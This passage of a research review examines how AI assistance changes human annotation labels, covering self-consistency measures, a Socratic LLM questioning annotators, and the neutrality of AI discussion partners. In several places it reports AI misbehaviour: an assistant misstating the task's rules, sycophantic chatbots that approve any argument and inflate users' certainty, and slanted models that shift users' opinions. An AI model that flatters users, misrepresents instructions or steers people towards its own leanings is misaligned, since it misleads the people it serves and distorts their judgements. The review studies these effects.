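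On other items, removing slips can raise agreement a lot. If 90% of both groups had said yes and the rest were slips, removing the slips would raise agreement from 0.82 to 1 without losing anyone's view. On an item that splits the pool 50–50, removing slips can't raise agreement, but copying the AI's suggestion half the time would raise it from 0.50 to 0.625. Researchers who know nothing about the groups could therefore check whether agreement rose on the evenly split items. They would need a separate set of unaided labels to pick those items, because items that look evenly split by chance will tend to look less so the next time, even without AI assistance.

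### When the example misleads

The calculation assumes that both groups slip equally often and in both directions, and that they copy equally often whatever they think of the suggestion. Real annotators may accept only the suggestions they like. If the model suggests "no", and half of the regulars copy it while the newcomers ignore it, the share answering "yes" becomes 90% among newcomers and 15% among regulars. This 75-point gap is the same as removing slips would produce. Comparing labels under opposite suggestions would distinguish the two explanations. If regulars copy only a "no", 15% of them would answer "yes" when the model suggests "no" and 30% when it suggests "yes". Removing slips would give 25% in both cases.

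A gap can also shrink because annotators notice something they had missed. Perhaps many regulars skim such posts and overlooked the threat in "last game" until the model flagged it. If their share rose from 30% to 65% for this reason, the result would look like copying. To distinguish correction from copying, researchers would have to ask the regulars later which label they stood by, and have them answer without the model's help.

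Finally, AI help may reduce both errors and perspectives. If it removed every slip and 20% of annotators copied a "yes", the shares would be 100% and 40%. The gap would still be 60 points, so a researcher might conclude that the help had changed nothing.

### Whether annotators agree with themselves

Self-consistency is how often an annotator gives an item the same label twice, with enough time in between to forget the first answer. At a 10% slip rate, someone with a settled view repeats a yes-or-no label 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). AI help that removes slips would raise this figure, but so would copying the AI's suggestion if the annotator saw the same one both times. Both labels therefore have to be given without AI help.

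The repeated labels then make settled judgements easier to identify. When someone gives the same label twice, the chance that both were slips is about 1% (0.01 ÷ 0.82). If the model's help removed every slip, annotators should change about 1% of these matching labels. If it removed none, they would change about 11% by accident. A much higher rate, concentrated where the model's label differed from theirs, would mean they were giving up judgements they had held before.

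Self-consistency doesn't show whether a label reflects a view or a mistake that someone makes every time. Fleisig and colleagues mention image labellers in Venezuela whose "errors" arose because some words and their translations refer to slightly different sets of objects in English and Spanish. Those labellers could have repeated every label perfectly. A changed label isn't always a mistake, either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The boundaries stayed much the same but many labels changed. The two versions went through much the same functions but started one step apart, which suggests a different reading of the story rather than carelessness.

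Few researchers ask annotators to label the same item twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found only 56 publications that did, among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. Where the time between labels was clear, annotators had mostly relabelled items in the same session, when they might remember their answers. For *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset on persuasion in teenagers' communication, annotators worked through about 175 other texts before relabelling one, as in the study by Markiewicz and colleagues, and could no longer see their earlier answers.

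### How much disagreement is stable

Abercrombie and colleagues also had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items from each of four tasks twice, two weeks apart. On average, people matched their own earlier label 74% of the time and another person's 67% of the time, so they contradicted themselves nearly as often as each other. Xu and Jurgens take their 25% inconsistency figure from this study. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the figure probably overstates inconsistency on ordinary items.

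Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, obtained similar figures for hate speech. They asked 22 German-English bilinguals to label 96 texts as hateful or not, then again at least two weeks later with half of the texts in the other language. Self-consistency was 74.5% and agreement between people was 64.2%.

These two numbers give a rough estimate of how far agreement could rise if nobody changed a settled view. A self-consistency of 74.5% corresponds to a slip rate of about 15%. Two people with the same view would then disagree 25.5% of the time, and two people with opposite views 74.5% of the time. Overall disagreement is 35.8%, so about 21% of pairs must hold opposite views. Removing every slip would therefore raise agreement from 64% to about 79%. If AI help raised it to 90% on a task like this, fewer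 slips alone would probably not explain the increase.

The estimate assumes that everyone is equally prone to slips, but individual self-consistency ranged from 20% to 91.6%. Choosing at random would give about 50%, so the person at 20% may have confused the two options in one of the rounds. People also tended to contradict themselves on the same texts where they disagreed with others, which makes it harder to separate the two kinds of disagreement.

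Majority labels were more stable than individual ones, at 88.4%, because independent slips partly cancel in a vote. A team that keeps only majority labels therefore has less to gain from removing slips, but copying can still affect its labels because everyone who copies moves in the same direction.

Other studies also find that people are more consistent with themselves than with others. Markiewicz and colleagues had people label persuasion techniques and report an average alpha of 0.44 between each person's first and second labels, against about 0.32 between people. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate the similarity of paired responses on a five-point scale. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point, yet alpha between people was 0.33 for similarity of meaning. These raters seem to have had stable standards that differed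 from person to person, although allowing a one-point difference is a lenient test of consistency.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that two annotators agreed much more when they scored the subjectivity of 250 texts a second time. Their original scores had barely correlated, but their new scores correlated at 0.68. Each annotator's new scores also correlated more strongly with the other's new scores than with his or her own old ones. The annotators may have come to understand the scale in a similar way between the rounds. If so, much of their early disagreement was about how to do the task rather than about the texts.

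Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues proposed that high self-consistency with low agreement between people indicates different perspectives, and that low values of both indicate an ambiguous or difficult item. To test this, two researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels had no significant relationship with the agreement figures. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with chance-corrected scores between 0.02 and 0.47, so the test may have failed because people can't easily recognise these categories.

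Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimate the noise in labels without classifying items. They define a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if asked many times, and use repeated questions to estimate how often recorded labels differ from it. They then evaluate models against individuals' primary labels. For online toxicity, even a model that predicted every majority label perfectly would score only 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a lot of disagreement seems to remain after slips are removed. The adjustment made little difference for object recognition. Gordon and colleagues warn that resolving disagreement too aggressively during annotation could hide it from their method. Labels that people had copied from a model could hide it too.

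In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the *VariErr NLI* data, in which four annotators judged whether their own and one another's reasons made sense. The chance of a reason being accepted varied with the pair of statements (a standard deviation of 0.97 on the model's scale), with the person judging (1.08), and with the combination of writer and judge (0.48). It hardly varied with the writer alone. Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly came from stable differences between people.

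The evidence for different readings is weaker than that suggests. Variation between judges means that some people were stricter than others, and a strict judge may read a sentence just as a lenient one does. Only the writer-and-judge combinations give direct evidence of whether certain people understood each other's readings. The four annotators formed 16 combinations, and in four of these people judged their own reasons, so leniency towards oneself may explain part of the effect. Chew and colleagues also note that people may agree because they share a shortcut or learned from the same examples.

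### Entropy and distance

Entropy measures how evenly an item's labels are spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of annotators who chose a label, and the sum runs over all the labels in use. In the forum example, entropy is 0.97 when everyone works alone, 0.95 without slips and 0.72 when half the annotators copy a "yes". With only two labels, entropy gives the same information as agreement. It is more useful with long lists of labels, because it responds more strongly than agreement to the loss of rare ones.

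Entropy measures how evenly the labels are split, regardless of which label is more common. A reversal from 90–10 to 10–90 leaves it at 0.47, while the shift from 90–10 to 45–55 in the earlier copying calculation raises it to 0.99. Entropy is also the same whether annotators hold firm, opposing views or are undecided and pick at random. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) gives some evidence for firm views. Its annotators could choose several labels for a pair of statements but chose just one in 83% of responses, though they might have chosen a different one a month later.

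A distance between the aided and unaided distributions does detect a reversal. The simplest such distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, which is the proportion of labels that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.20 when half the annotators copy a "yes" on the forum post and 0.025 when help removes the slips. Xu and Jurgens mention two alternatives that researchers use to train models on label distributions, the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences. The first becomes infinite if aided annotators never use a label that unaided ones did, so the second, which is always finite, is more practical for small groups.

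Any distance should be compared with a baseline, because two unaided groups will differ too. If two groups of five people label the forum post, the average distance between them is 0.24, which is more than copying causes in a large pool. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends repeating whole annotation tasks at different times to measure how stable the combined labels are. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) similarly collected crowd comparisons of 500 pairs of arguments again a few months after the original task, with at least seven judgements per pair each time. The share of votes for a given argument correlated at 0.81 between the two rounds. To stand out, AI help would have to change the shares more than repeating the task did.

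Distances also miss changes that cancel out across groups. Suppose a tool suggests "yes" to a random 60% of annotators and "no" to the rest, to preserve the original distribution, and everyone copies the suggestion. Newcomers and regulars now both say yes 60% of the time, so the 60-point gap between them has disappeared, but the distance, the change in entropy and the change in agreement are all zero.

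### Reasons and minority labels

People's reasons can also become more alike without any label changing. One annotator might call the blender review sarcastic because of "nine-dollar" and another because "exactly what you would expect" sounds like faint praise. If both adopted a model's explanation, every measure of labels would stay the same. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) collected written reasons and found that people gave the same label for different reasons in about 13% of its data. Researchers can't reliably infer such reasons from the text alone. The study's categories, based on annotators' explanations, matched an earlier classification by linguists only weakly, with an alpha of 0.30.

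Comparing the range of reasons annotators give with and without AI help would reveal some of this loss. But a model can change how people write without changing what they think, and people who interpret an item the same way may describe it differently. A team also has to decide which reasons count as distinct, which is itself a subjective annotation task.

For perspectivists, the most direct measure is how many of the minority labels chosen by unaided annotators still appear when annotators have AI help. But slips produce minority labels too. If five people all intend to say yes and each has a 10% chance of slipping, at least one "no" appears 41% of the time. A view that 20% of annotators really hold appears in a panel of five only 67% of the time. The same problem arose in the study of written reasons, where labels varied even on 12 items that had once been unanimous. Counting only minority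 labels that an annotator gave twice would exclude most slips but take more work.

The choice of filter can decide which minority labels a dataset keeps. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel and colleagues filtered labels by each annotator's second look at their own reasons. They also tried a peer filter, which kept only labels with a reason that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The peer filter gave higher agreement (0.69 rather than 0.50) but fewer labels per item (an average of 1.28 rather than 1.50). It excluded 92 reasons for the "neutral" label that their writers still thought made sense. Some of those reasons may have been bad, but the higher agreement doesn't show how many.

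### Why demographic groups are a poor stand-in for perspectives

Measuring the gap requires sorting annotators into groups, and demographic details are the easiest to collect. *GRASP* (2023) provides a framework for testing whether disagreement is associated with characteristics such as gender and age. Even a significant association is weak evidence about individuals, and assuming otherwise is known as the ecological fallacy. In the forum example, a quarter of the regulars find the post hostile even without slips. If AI help led that quarter to say no, the gap would widen from 75 points to 100 while one view disappeared from the regulars' answers.

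Demographic details may not predict the disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues cite hate-speech research which found that gender and education did not. Social media use and opinions on whether toxic content is a problem helped a great deal in predicting people's labels. Demographic details can also be unreliable. In the data that *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) used, some annotators had given conflicting answers, such as two different age groups, and the researchers kept each person's most frequent answer.

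Political images are a partial exception, since party and other identities do shape how Americans rate them. But Sirotkina finds that different identities divide raters on different images, and that identities sometimes matter in combination, as with Democratic women and Republican men. A team that compared only men with women might see no gap on an image that divided the parties, and so have no gap to measure when AI help changed people's ratings.

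The team could instead group annotators by how they label. Everyone would first judge a set of forum posts alone, and the team would split the annotators into a stricter half and a more lenient half, then compare the halves on new posts, with and without AI help. The posts have to be new because mistakes in the first round will have put some people in the wrong half, and the gap would shrink on a second measurement even if nobody copied the AI's suggestions. This method captures only differences that carry over from one post to the next, so it would miss someone who reads most posts as others do but knows that "last game" has been a threat on this forum before.

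## Whether an AI that only asks questions changes the label

An annotator who knows that "last game" has been used as a threat on a forum can't explain this by clicking "hostile". A discussion would let that annotator give the reason, and would give someone who misread the post a chance to notice the mistake. Khadar and colleagues tested whether their Socratic assistant could serve the same purpose as a discussion without proposing a label. They compared it with an earlier experiment in which people discussed labels with each other.

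### How people discuss labels

Researchers had annotators exchange reasons well before LLMs could take part. A 2016 system called MicroTalk showed people a written argument against their label and let them reconsider. This improved accuracy, but people couldn't reply to the argument. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) added live discussion and tried it on two tasks. In the first, annotators decided whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, using 40 short reviews that had split five earlier annotators 3–2. In the second, they decided whether each of 40 sentences indicated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. Official guidelines provided a known answer for 25 of those sentences.

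The researchers recruited 316 crowdworkers, who each labelled ten items alone. Software then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The members gave their reasons in a group chat over two rounds and relabelled the item privately, with "irresolvable" as an extra option. They could earn a $0.50 bonus for each disputed item on which the whole group chose the right answer.

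Discussion made the relation labels more accurate. One comparison group of 24 people only relabelled the items, and another of 26 saw who had disagreed with them but not why. Neither group's labels were detectably more accurate than people's first labels. Exchanging reasons therefore seems to have mattered more than looking at the items again, although groups this small could miss a modest benefit from a second look.

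Groups that began with a 2–1 split settled on the majority's label about half the time. Otherwise, they adopted the dissenter's label or failed to agree. Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the dispute on subjectivity, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. A perspectivist would want disagreements of that kind to remain after discussion.

The method is awkward to organise. Participants had to return at fixed times over about four hours, and 22% didn't complete every stage.

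### How the assistant questions an annotator

Khadar and colleagues reused the 40 reviews and 40 sentences with 133 participants in the United States, recruited through Prolific. Each person labelled one review and one sentence and rated their confidence in each label as "very sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Participants then discussed the two items with the assistant in separate chats, sending at least two messages in each, and labelled the items again. At least three people labelled each item.

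The chat follows elenchus, the part of the Socratic method in which the questioner tests a claim against the reasons given for it and against other cases. For example, one participant thought a review was sarcastic because of its title, "Love at First Sip? Not". The assistant asked whether the title "Didn't Like This At All" would have changed this judgement. The participant said it would, because the sarcasm was in the play on words. The label stayed the same, but the exchange gave the research team a record of what this participant counted as sarcasm.

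The assistant ran on Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's Claude 3 models. Its prompt included the item, the task instructions, and the annotator's label and confidence. It had to ask one question at a time, use casual language and keep each message to three sentences. It could invent counterexamples, but if the annotator asked for outside information, it had to decline and ask what they already knew.

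The researchers went through six major versions of the prompt before the assistant behaved as they wanted. LLMs may not ask this kind of question by default. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) found that LLMs discussing labels with one another asked none of the clarifying or probing questions that human coders often ask.

The prompt also told the assistant not to draw its own conclusions about the data. This is hard to reconcile with the instruction to approve sound reasoning, because the assistant can't tell whether reasoning is sound without judging how well the text supports the label.

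### How often people changed their labels

A flip is a change between an annotator's first and final label for the same item. The table compares flip rates in the two experiments, leaving out changes to "Not Sure" or "irresolvable".

| Task | Labels that flipped, Khadar and colleagues | Labels that flipped, Schaekermann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 6.15% | 11.44% |
| Relations | 23.85% | 7.63% |

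With the assistant, these rates correspond to 8 flips among 130 sarcasm labels and 31 among 130 relation labels. The difference between the experiments was statistically significant for relations but not for sarcasm.

The human rates include labels that nobody discussed, because groups discussed only items on which their members disagreed. The rates therefore don't show that the assistant changed people's minds about relations three times as often as other people did. Khadar and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, which could be large. Their comparison uses 3,320 labels from the earlier project, of which about 300 flipped. Schaekermann and colleagues analysed 308 groups with 822 participants in total, counting a person once for each discussion. If those groups account for most of the discussions and most of the flips, people changed more than a third of the labels they discussed. That would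 be over twice the 15% that flipped across both tasks with the assistant. This is only a rough estimate, because the two papers may count the data differently.

Even that comparison would be imperfect, because the groups discussed disputed items while the assistant questioned everyone. The experiments also took place years apart, on different platforms, and only the earlier one paid a bonus that depended on agreement within the group.

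A more basic problem is that Khadar and colleagues had no group that relabelled the items without the assistant. Some labels would have flipped anyway. In the self-consistency studies, people contradicted about a quarter of their own labels after two weeks without AI. They would probably change fewer after a few minutes, while they still remember their first answer. But being asked again might suggest that the first answer was wrong, and writing out a reason might expose a slip even if nobody replied. The earlier experiment's comparison groups offer some reassurance about accuracy, but the researchers don't report how many labels those groups flipped.

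### Why labels moved towards "not expressed"

Of the 31 flips on relations, 24 went from "expressed" to "not expressed" (18.46% of all relation labels) and 7 went the other way. Some imbalance is expected because "expressed" was the more common first answer. On the sentences with known answers that the researchers analysed, people first chose it 43 times out of 71. If the other sentences had a similar starting split and flips were equally likely from either label, the 31 flips would have divided about 19 to 12. The actual imbalance is larger, although the numbers are small. It could reflect corrected mistakes, a stricter standard that annotators learned from the assistant, or the model's bias towards "not expressed".

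There is some evidence of correction. The researchers measured accuracy on 21 sentences with known answers, and it rose from 53.52% to 64.79%. In labels, the results were:

| Correct answer | Number of labels | Right before the chat | Right after the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed | 26 | 18 | 17 |
| Not expressed | 45 | 20 | 29 |

After the chat, the annotators got 46 of the 71 labels right, only one more than someone who answered "not expressed" every time would have (45, or 63.4%). Accuracy could therefore rise because annotators chose "not expressed" more often, even if they read no more carefully.

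But the annotators' changes were selective. The number of "expressed" labels fell from 43 to 33, a net loss of nine wrong labels and one right one. If the annotators had switched ten of the 43 at random, about four of those ten would have been right.

The paper compares the final accuracy of 64.79% in the assistant experiment with 48.86% after human discussion, but part of this gap comes from the mix of sentences. "Not expressed" was the correct answer for about 74% of the labels in the human experiment and 63% in the assistant experiment, and people in the human experiment made most of their mistakes on such sentences. With the assistant experiment's mix, accuracy in the human experiment would have been about 54% before discussion and 55% after. Both sets of annotators would then have started with about the same accuracy, and the final gap would be 9 percentage points instead of 16. The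 undiscussed labels may explain some of the rest, since they dilute any improvement from human discussion.

The evidence for a stricter standard comes from the chats. The assistant sometimes told annotators that a sentence had to state the relation explicitly, although the task also allowed implied relations. Khadar and colleagues call such misrepresentation the assistant's most harmful behaviour and report that it led to some flips. One participant thanked the assistant for clearing up the difference between "directly expressed" and "just implied". The researchers say that the assistant corrected misunderstandings of the task more often than it misrepresented the task.

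One sentence in the dataset says that Litvinenko died of poisoning "in his home in London", and annotators had to decide whether the sentence expressed that he lived in London. Having a home there implies living there, but the sentence doesn't say so outright. An annotator who had learned the assistant's mistaken rule might switch to "not expressed".

A rule that is too strict can still improve accuracy if annotators start out too lenient. Schaekermann and colleagues told workers not to rely on inferences from missing information, but most mistakes on the known sentences were still wrong answers of "expressed", so almost any push towards strictness would remove more mistakes than it added. Sentences that state the relation outright would keep their label, so the strict rule could produce the same selective pattern as genuine correction. Sentences that only imply the relation, but for which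 "expressed" is still the correct answer, would distinguish the two, because the strict rule should change correct answers that genuine correction would leave alone. The experiment has only 26 labels on all the "expressed" sentences, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

The known answers also cover only some of the label changes. Across all 40 sentences, "not expressed" gained a net 17 labels, 10 of them on the 21 sentences in the accuracy analysis. The other seven were on sentences that mostly have no known answer, so it is unclear whether those changes were improvements.

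The model may also have favoured "not expressed" on particular sentences, whatever rule it applied, and this leaning might explain the strict rule. The paper quotes one chat in which the model named "not expressed" as the more accurate label. Checking for such a leaning would require the model's own label for every sentence, to see whether annotators moved towards it even where it was wrong. Khadar and colleagues report no labels from the model, so its influence remains unmeasured.

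### What approval adds

Khadar and colleagues read the chat logs and described four roles that the assistant played. It asked people for evidence and for an explanation of how the evidence supported the label, used hypothetical cases to explore the boundary between labels, restated people's reasoning, and approved their label when it judged that they had discussed the label enough.

An assistant can change a person's label by asking for evidence, without making an argument. One participant had labelled a review straightforward. The assistant asked whether any parts of it could be read as sarcastic, and the participant found one and changed the label. The assistant asked only for evidence against the participant's choice, so the question was even-handed only if the assistant also asked participants who first chose "sarcastic" whether any parts could be read as straightforward.

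An assistant that restates a participant's view can also strengthen it. The assistant's messages averaged 449 characters and the participants' 105, so the assistant supplied much of the wording. One participant wrote that being "brought up" in Los Angeles was almost the same as having lived there. The assistant called this reasonable and added that the phrase implied a long stay rather than a visit. The participant now had a better argument for the same label, partly supplied by the assistant.

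Approval was the assistant's most common type of message. Participants could move on after sending two messages, but they often continued, and their commitment to gaining its approval surprised the researchers. If the assistant approved "not expressed" sooner than "expressed", participants would have had a reason to switch. The logs could show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't break down approvals by label.

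The assistant's approval also makes the rise in confidence harder to interpret. Participants were "very sure" of 57.52% of their labels before the chat and 85.34% after it, while in the human discussion experiment the share barely moved, from 65.72% to 66.39%. The researchers interpret the increase, together with what participants told them, as a sign that the labels better matched people's underlying perspectives. But the assistant's opening message told everyone that it was there to "make sure you are confident" about their choice, and one approval message quoted in the paper encouraged the participant to relabel the item with "high confidence". Participants next saw a form asking for their label and how sure they were of it.

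Some participants seem to have treated the chatbot's approval as evidence. One said that if the chatbot understood the distinction, other people would probably understand it too. This confidence may have been misplaced, since about 35% of the labels on the 21 known sentences were still wrong after the chat.

Other participants found the assistant too forceful or too agreeable. One felt it would never accept their inference as valid. Another called it "an echo chamber", and a third said one could "steam roll" it. An assistant that accepts any argument preserves the annotator's label but doesn't test whether the label was a mistake.

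### Whether annotators kept their own views

The sarcasm task gives the best evidence that questioning can leave subjective judgements unchanged. Excluding changes to "Not Sure", people kept 122 of 130 labels, even though the reviews came from earlier work that had chosen them because readers disagreed about them. If all eight changed labels had moved in the same direction, the overall share of "sarcastic" labels would still have changed by only 6 percentage points. Suggestions shifted individuals' choices by at least 11 points in the experiment on community conversations, but the tasks are too different to attribute the larger shift solely to the use of suggestions instead of questions.

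This result counts against the idea that any conversation with an LLM pulls subjective labels strongly towards one reading. It is less informative about whether people reconsidered their views. They may have kept their labels because the assistant approved almost any argument, or because they had committed to them a few minutes earlier. Only six labels across both tasks became "Not Sure", the option meant to record ambiguity.

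Each participant had only one chat about sarcasm, so the experiment also can't show whether annotators would pick up the assistant's definition over hundreds of chats. If they did, their first labels would become more alike while the flip rate stayed low.

The researchers could have tested whether perspectives survived by comparing how often people who labelled the same item agreed before and after the chats. At least three people labelled each item, which is too few to estimate one item's label distribution but enough to roughly estimate average agreement across 40 items. The researchers report flip rates per person and per item, but not this comparison. They also asked participants whether the chatbot had made them doubt or change their original answer. The paper doesn't give the responses, which would have shown how many people attributed a flip to the chatbot.

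Khadar and colleagues are more cautious about influence in their ethics discussion than in their results. They write that an overly contentious LLM could override annotators' perspectives, and that this happened in some of the failed chats. They also worry that an assistant could help people so much with their thinking that they come to rely on it and rationalise its responses. Its questions could also push against unusual but legitimate views that its training data doesn't cover. These problems would affect some annotators more than others, so an average flip rate could hide them.

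The researchers raise the opposite possibility in their limitations section. Participants could always ignore the assistant or eventually persuade it, so they had less need to compromise than people in a group discussion. This may preserve mistakes as well as minority views. The researchers call for further work to separate the effects of talking to an AI from those of discussion itself.

The time it takes limits how widely a team could use the method. Participants spent 15.4 minutes on average labelling and discussing two items, or nearly eight minutes each. The human discussion experiment took about an hour of work for ten items, or six minutes each, though people didn't discuss every item they labelled. The assistant seems to reduce waiting and coordination more than working time. A team with thousands of items would probably reserve it for disputed ones, and people with minority views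 would then face the extra questioning that Khadar and colleagues warn about.

### When there are more than two labels

Both tasks offered only two labels, so questioning one brought up the other. Many annotation projects have long lists of labels, and an annotator may overlook one. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* looked for clues about speakers in more than 10,000 texts. They missed that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" might indicate a vegetarian speaker, but an LLM caught it. An assistant that questioned them only about the labels they had chosen might never have brought up the speaker's diet.

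*When Models Disagree* (2026) uses a different procedure that can reveal readings an annotator missed. One annotator labelled 40 public comments alone, supporting each label with a short quotation. The annotator then saw labels and supporting quotations from four LLMs, and could keep the original label, adopt one of theirs or write a new one. This procedure shows the annotator more than one alternative, but it also provides many labels to copy. The study had only one annotator, so it can't show whether several people's labels would become more alike.

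A Socratic assistant could instead ask about labels the annotator hadn't chosen, such as whether the Italian speaker's remark suggested anything about diet. But with dozens of labels it could ask about only a few, and annotators would have reason to think it had selected them as plausible. Its questions would then work much like a list of suggested labels.

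## How neutral AI discussion partners are, and how well they convey other views

Khadar and colleagues instructed their assistant to be impartial, and it only occasionally told anyone which label was better. That doesn't show that it was neutral, because "neutral" can mean different things. A discussion partner is reticent if it states no opinion of its own. It is even-handed if it treats each side's arguments alike, for instance by demanding as much evidence for "not sarcastic" as for "sarcastic". It is strictly neutral if it doesn't move people towards any particular answer. Only strict neutrality is about the assistant's effect on the labels, so a team can't establish it by reading the assistant's instructions.

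A partner can have one of these properties without the others. An assistant that always argues against the annotator's first label isn't reticent, but it would be neutral if it persuaded the same share of people from each side. An assistant that never voices an opinion could still push everyone towards the label "sarcastic" through the questions it chooses.

Even-handedness and neutrality conflict when the text favours one reading. If the blender review had said "Broke on day one, just what I always wanted", an assistant that scrutinised both labels equally would lead most people who had chosen "not sarcastic" to change their minds. The research team would welcome this shift in one direction. Neutrality is a sensible goal only for items that attentive people read differently.

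### How a question can favour a label

Suppose Ana and Ben have both labelled the original blender review, "Does exactly what you would expect of a nine-dollar blender", as "not sarcastic". The assistant asks Ana what people expect of a nine-dollar blender. "Not much," she says. It then asks whether meeting that expectation is a compliment. Ana decides it isn't and changes her label to "sarcastic".

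Ben's assistant asks whether he would feel cheated if he paid nine dollars for a blender and it worked. He says he would be pleased. The assistant then asks whether a pleased customer might write this review. Ben says yes, keeps his label and is more sure of it than before.

Neither assistant named a label or said anything false. Both reasonably asked about the price, but each chose the implication of a low price that supported one reading. An observer who saw only Ana's conversation might think the assistant had helped her notice something. The slant is visible only when the question she was asked is compared with Ben's.

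Asking every annotator the same question can also favour one label. If annotators are deciding whether a review is sarcastic, the question "Which words support your label?" is easier to answer for those who think it is sincere. They can point to the whole review, since every word makes sense literally, while someone who hears dry understatement has no single word to point to, because the mockery lies in the tone. The question will therefore tend to move people towards "not sarcastic".

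A team could write questions in pairs and ask every annotator both, in random order. Ana would then also hear Ben's question about feeling cheated. Pairing would make the assistant more even-handed, but it wouldn't remove a bias like the one in the question about words. To find that bias, the team would have to look at which labels people gave up.

### Slanted models and agreeable ones

The clearest evidence that people take on a model's views comes from models with a deliberate slant. In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text in favour of social media, and others had one that suggested text against it. The slant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in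 a survey afterwards. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is several generations old, and it only suggested how to continue the text, without holding a conversation. An assistant that restates an annotator's reasoning also supplies words, so it might have a similar effect.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* that people who talked to a model with a liberal or conservative slant moved towards that slant, even when their own party was on the other side.

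Chat models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. An assistant that approved every first label would be perfectly neutral, since annotators who were split 60–40 before the conversation would still be split 60–40 after it. But it would give someone who had misread the review the same approval as someone with a considered view, and the person who had misread it might then be harder to correct.

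In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. Agreeable chatbots can therefore drive people further apart, whereas critics of AI-assisted annotation usually fear that AI will make judgements more alike. This is only partly good for a dataset, because some of the differences that agreement strengthens are mistakes.

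Participants in those experiments considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones biased. If annotators judge assistants the same way, their answers about whether an assistant was fair will mostly show whether it agreed with them.

An assistant that argues back avoids easy approval but takes more effort. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compares two kinds of political conversation with an AI. In one, the AI opens with a provocative remark and challenges the participant to answer it. In the other, it looks for common ground. The median conversation lasted 16.3 minutes. Participants rated the mental effort at 7.02 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 6.41 for those who did a writing task without AI. Few annotation projects could spend that much time and effort on each item.

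Conversation can also change how people see a position without changing their own. In the experiment reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers set a chatbot's party and stance relative to the participant's. They measured separately how participants felt about the other party and whether participants' own positions had moved. Annotation studies could make the same distinction. After a good discussion, Ana might understand why Ben calls the review sincere and still label it sarcastic. A study that counted only changed labels would record no effect from that discussion.

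### Moderation without advocacy

An AI that doesn't argue for a side can still make opinions more alike. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, describes two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants, in which an AI prompted people to state the arguments for their position. In the first experiment, this prompting moderated extreme positions on gun rules related to mental health, compared with reflective writing or using an AI that helped people regulate their emotions or corrected their grammar.

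The second experiment compared questioning with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, so the change went beyond their survey answers. The comparison group matters because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, even without any intervention.

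Such a partner could be neutral and still reduce differences between people's ratings. Suppose four people rate the hostility of a forum post from 0 to 10 and choose 1, 3, 7 and 9. After questioning, the people who chose 1 and 9 each move two points towards the middle, so the ratings are 3, 3, 7 and 7. The average is still 5, but the average gap between two people has fallen from 4.7 to 2.7. Yes-or-no labels, with yes for anything above 5, would have been the same before and after the questioning.

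Switching the model's preferred answer wouldn't reveal this effect either, because the model doesn't have one. The four people's ratings have become more alike even though they are still independent, so independence protects a dataset from a model's preferences but doesn't guarantee that differences between people's ratings survive.

Whether this counts as homogenisation depends on whether the lost differences were real. The working paper offers some evidence that they weren't. Moderation was concentrated among people who initially had little confidence in their position and rarely dealt with the other party. Some of them may have given an extreme answer without much thought, in which case the milder one represents them better. An analysis of the conversations attributed the change to people considering other perspectives more, rather than to better arguments.

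But someone who softens a position after considering another perspective may have given up a defensible view rather than corrected a mistake. The effect was also stronger among people who tend to follow cues from political elites. They may have given a balanced answer because they sensed that one was expected.

Asking people again later would help to separate these explanations, and the follow-up after one month found that only some of the changes had lasted. Where people returned to their old position, an answer recorded straight after the conversation, which is when annotation teams record labels, would have captured a temporary state.

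Participants felt as much in control after questioning as after the other activities. The paper takes this as a sign that they kept their autonomy, but people don't always notice when something has influenced them.

### Groups that are steered or smoothed over

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, observed influence from LLM facilitators alongside increased trust. In groups of three, 879 people discussed how to divide a real donation budget among charities. Each participant proposed a division, talked with the others for five minutes, and then proposed a final one. The first study compared three models given a simple instruction to help the group. The second compared discussions without AI to discussions in which Gemini 2.5 Flash either summarised what people said or followed principles for dealing with problems such as premature agreement.

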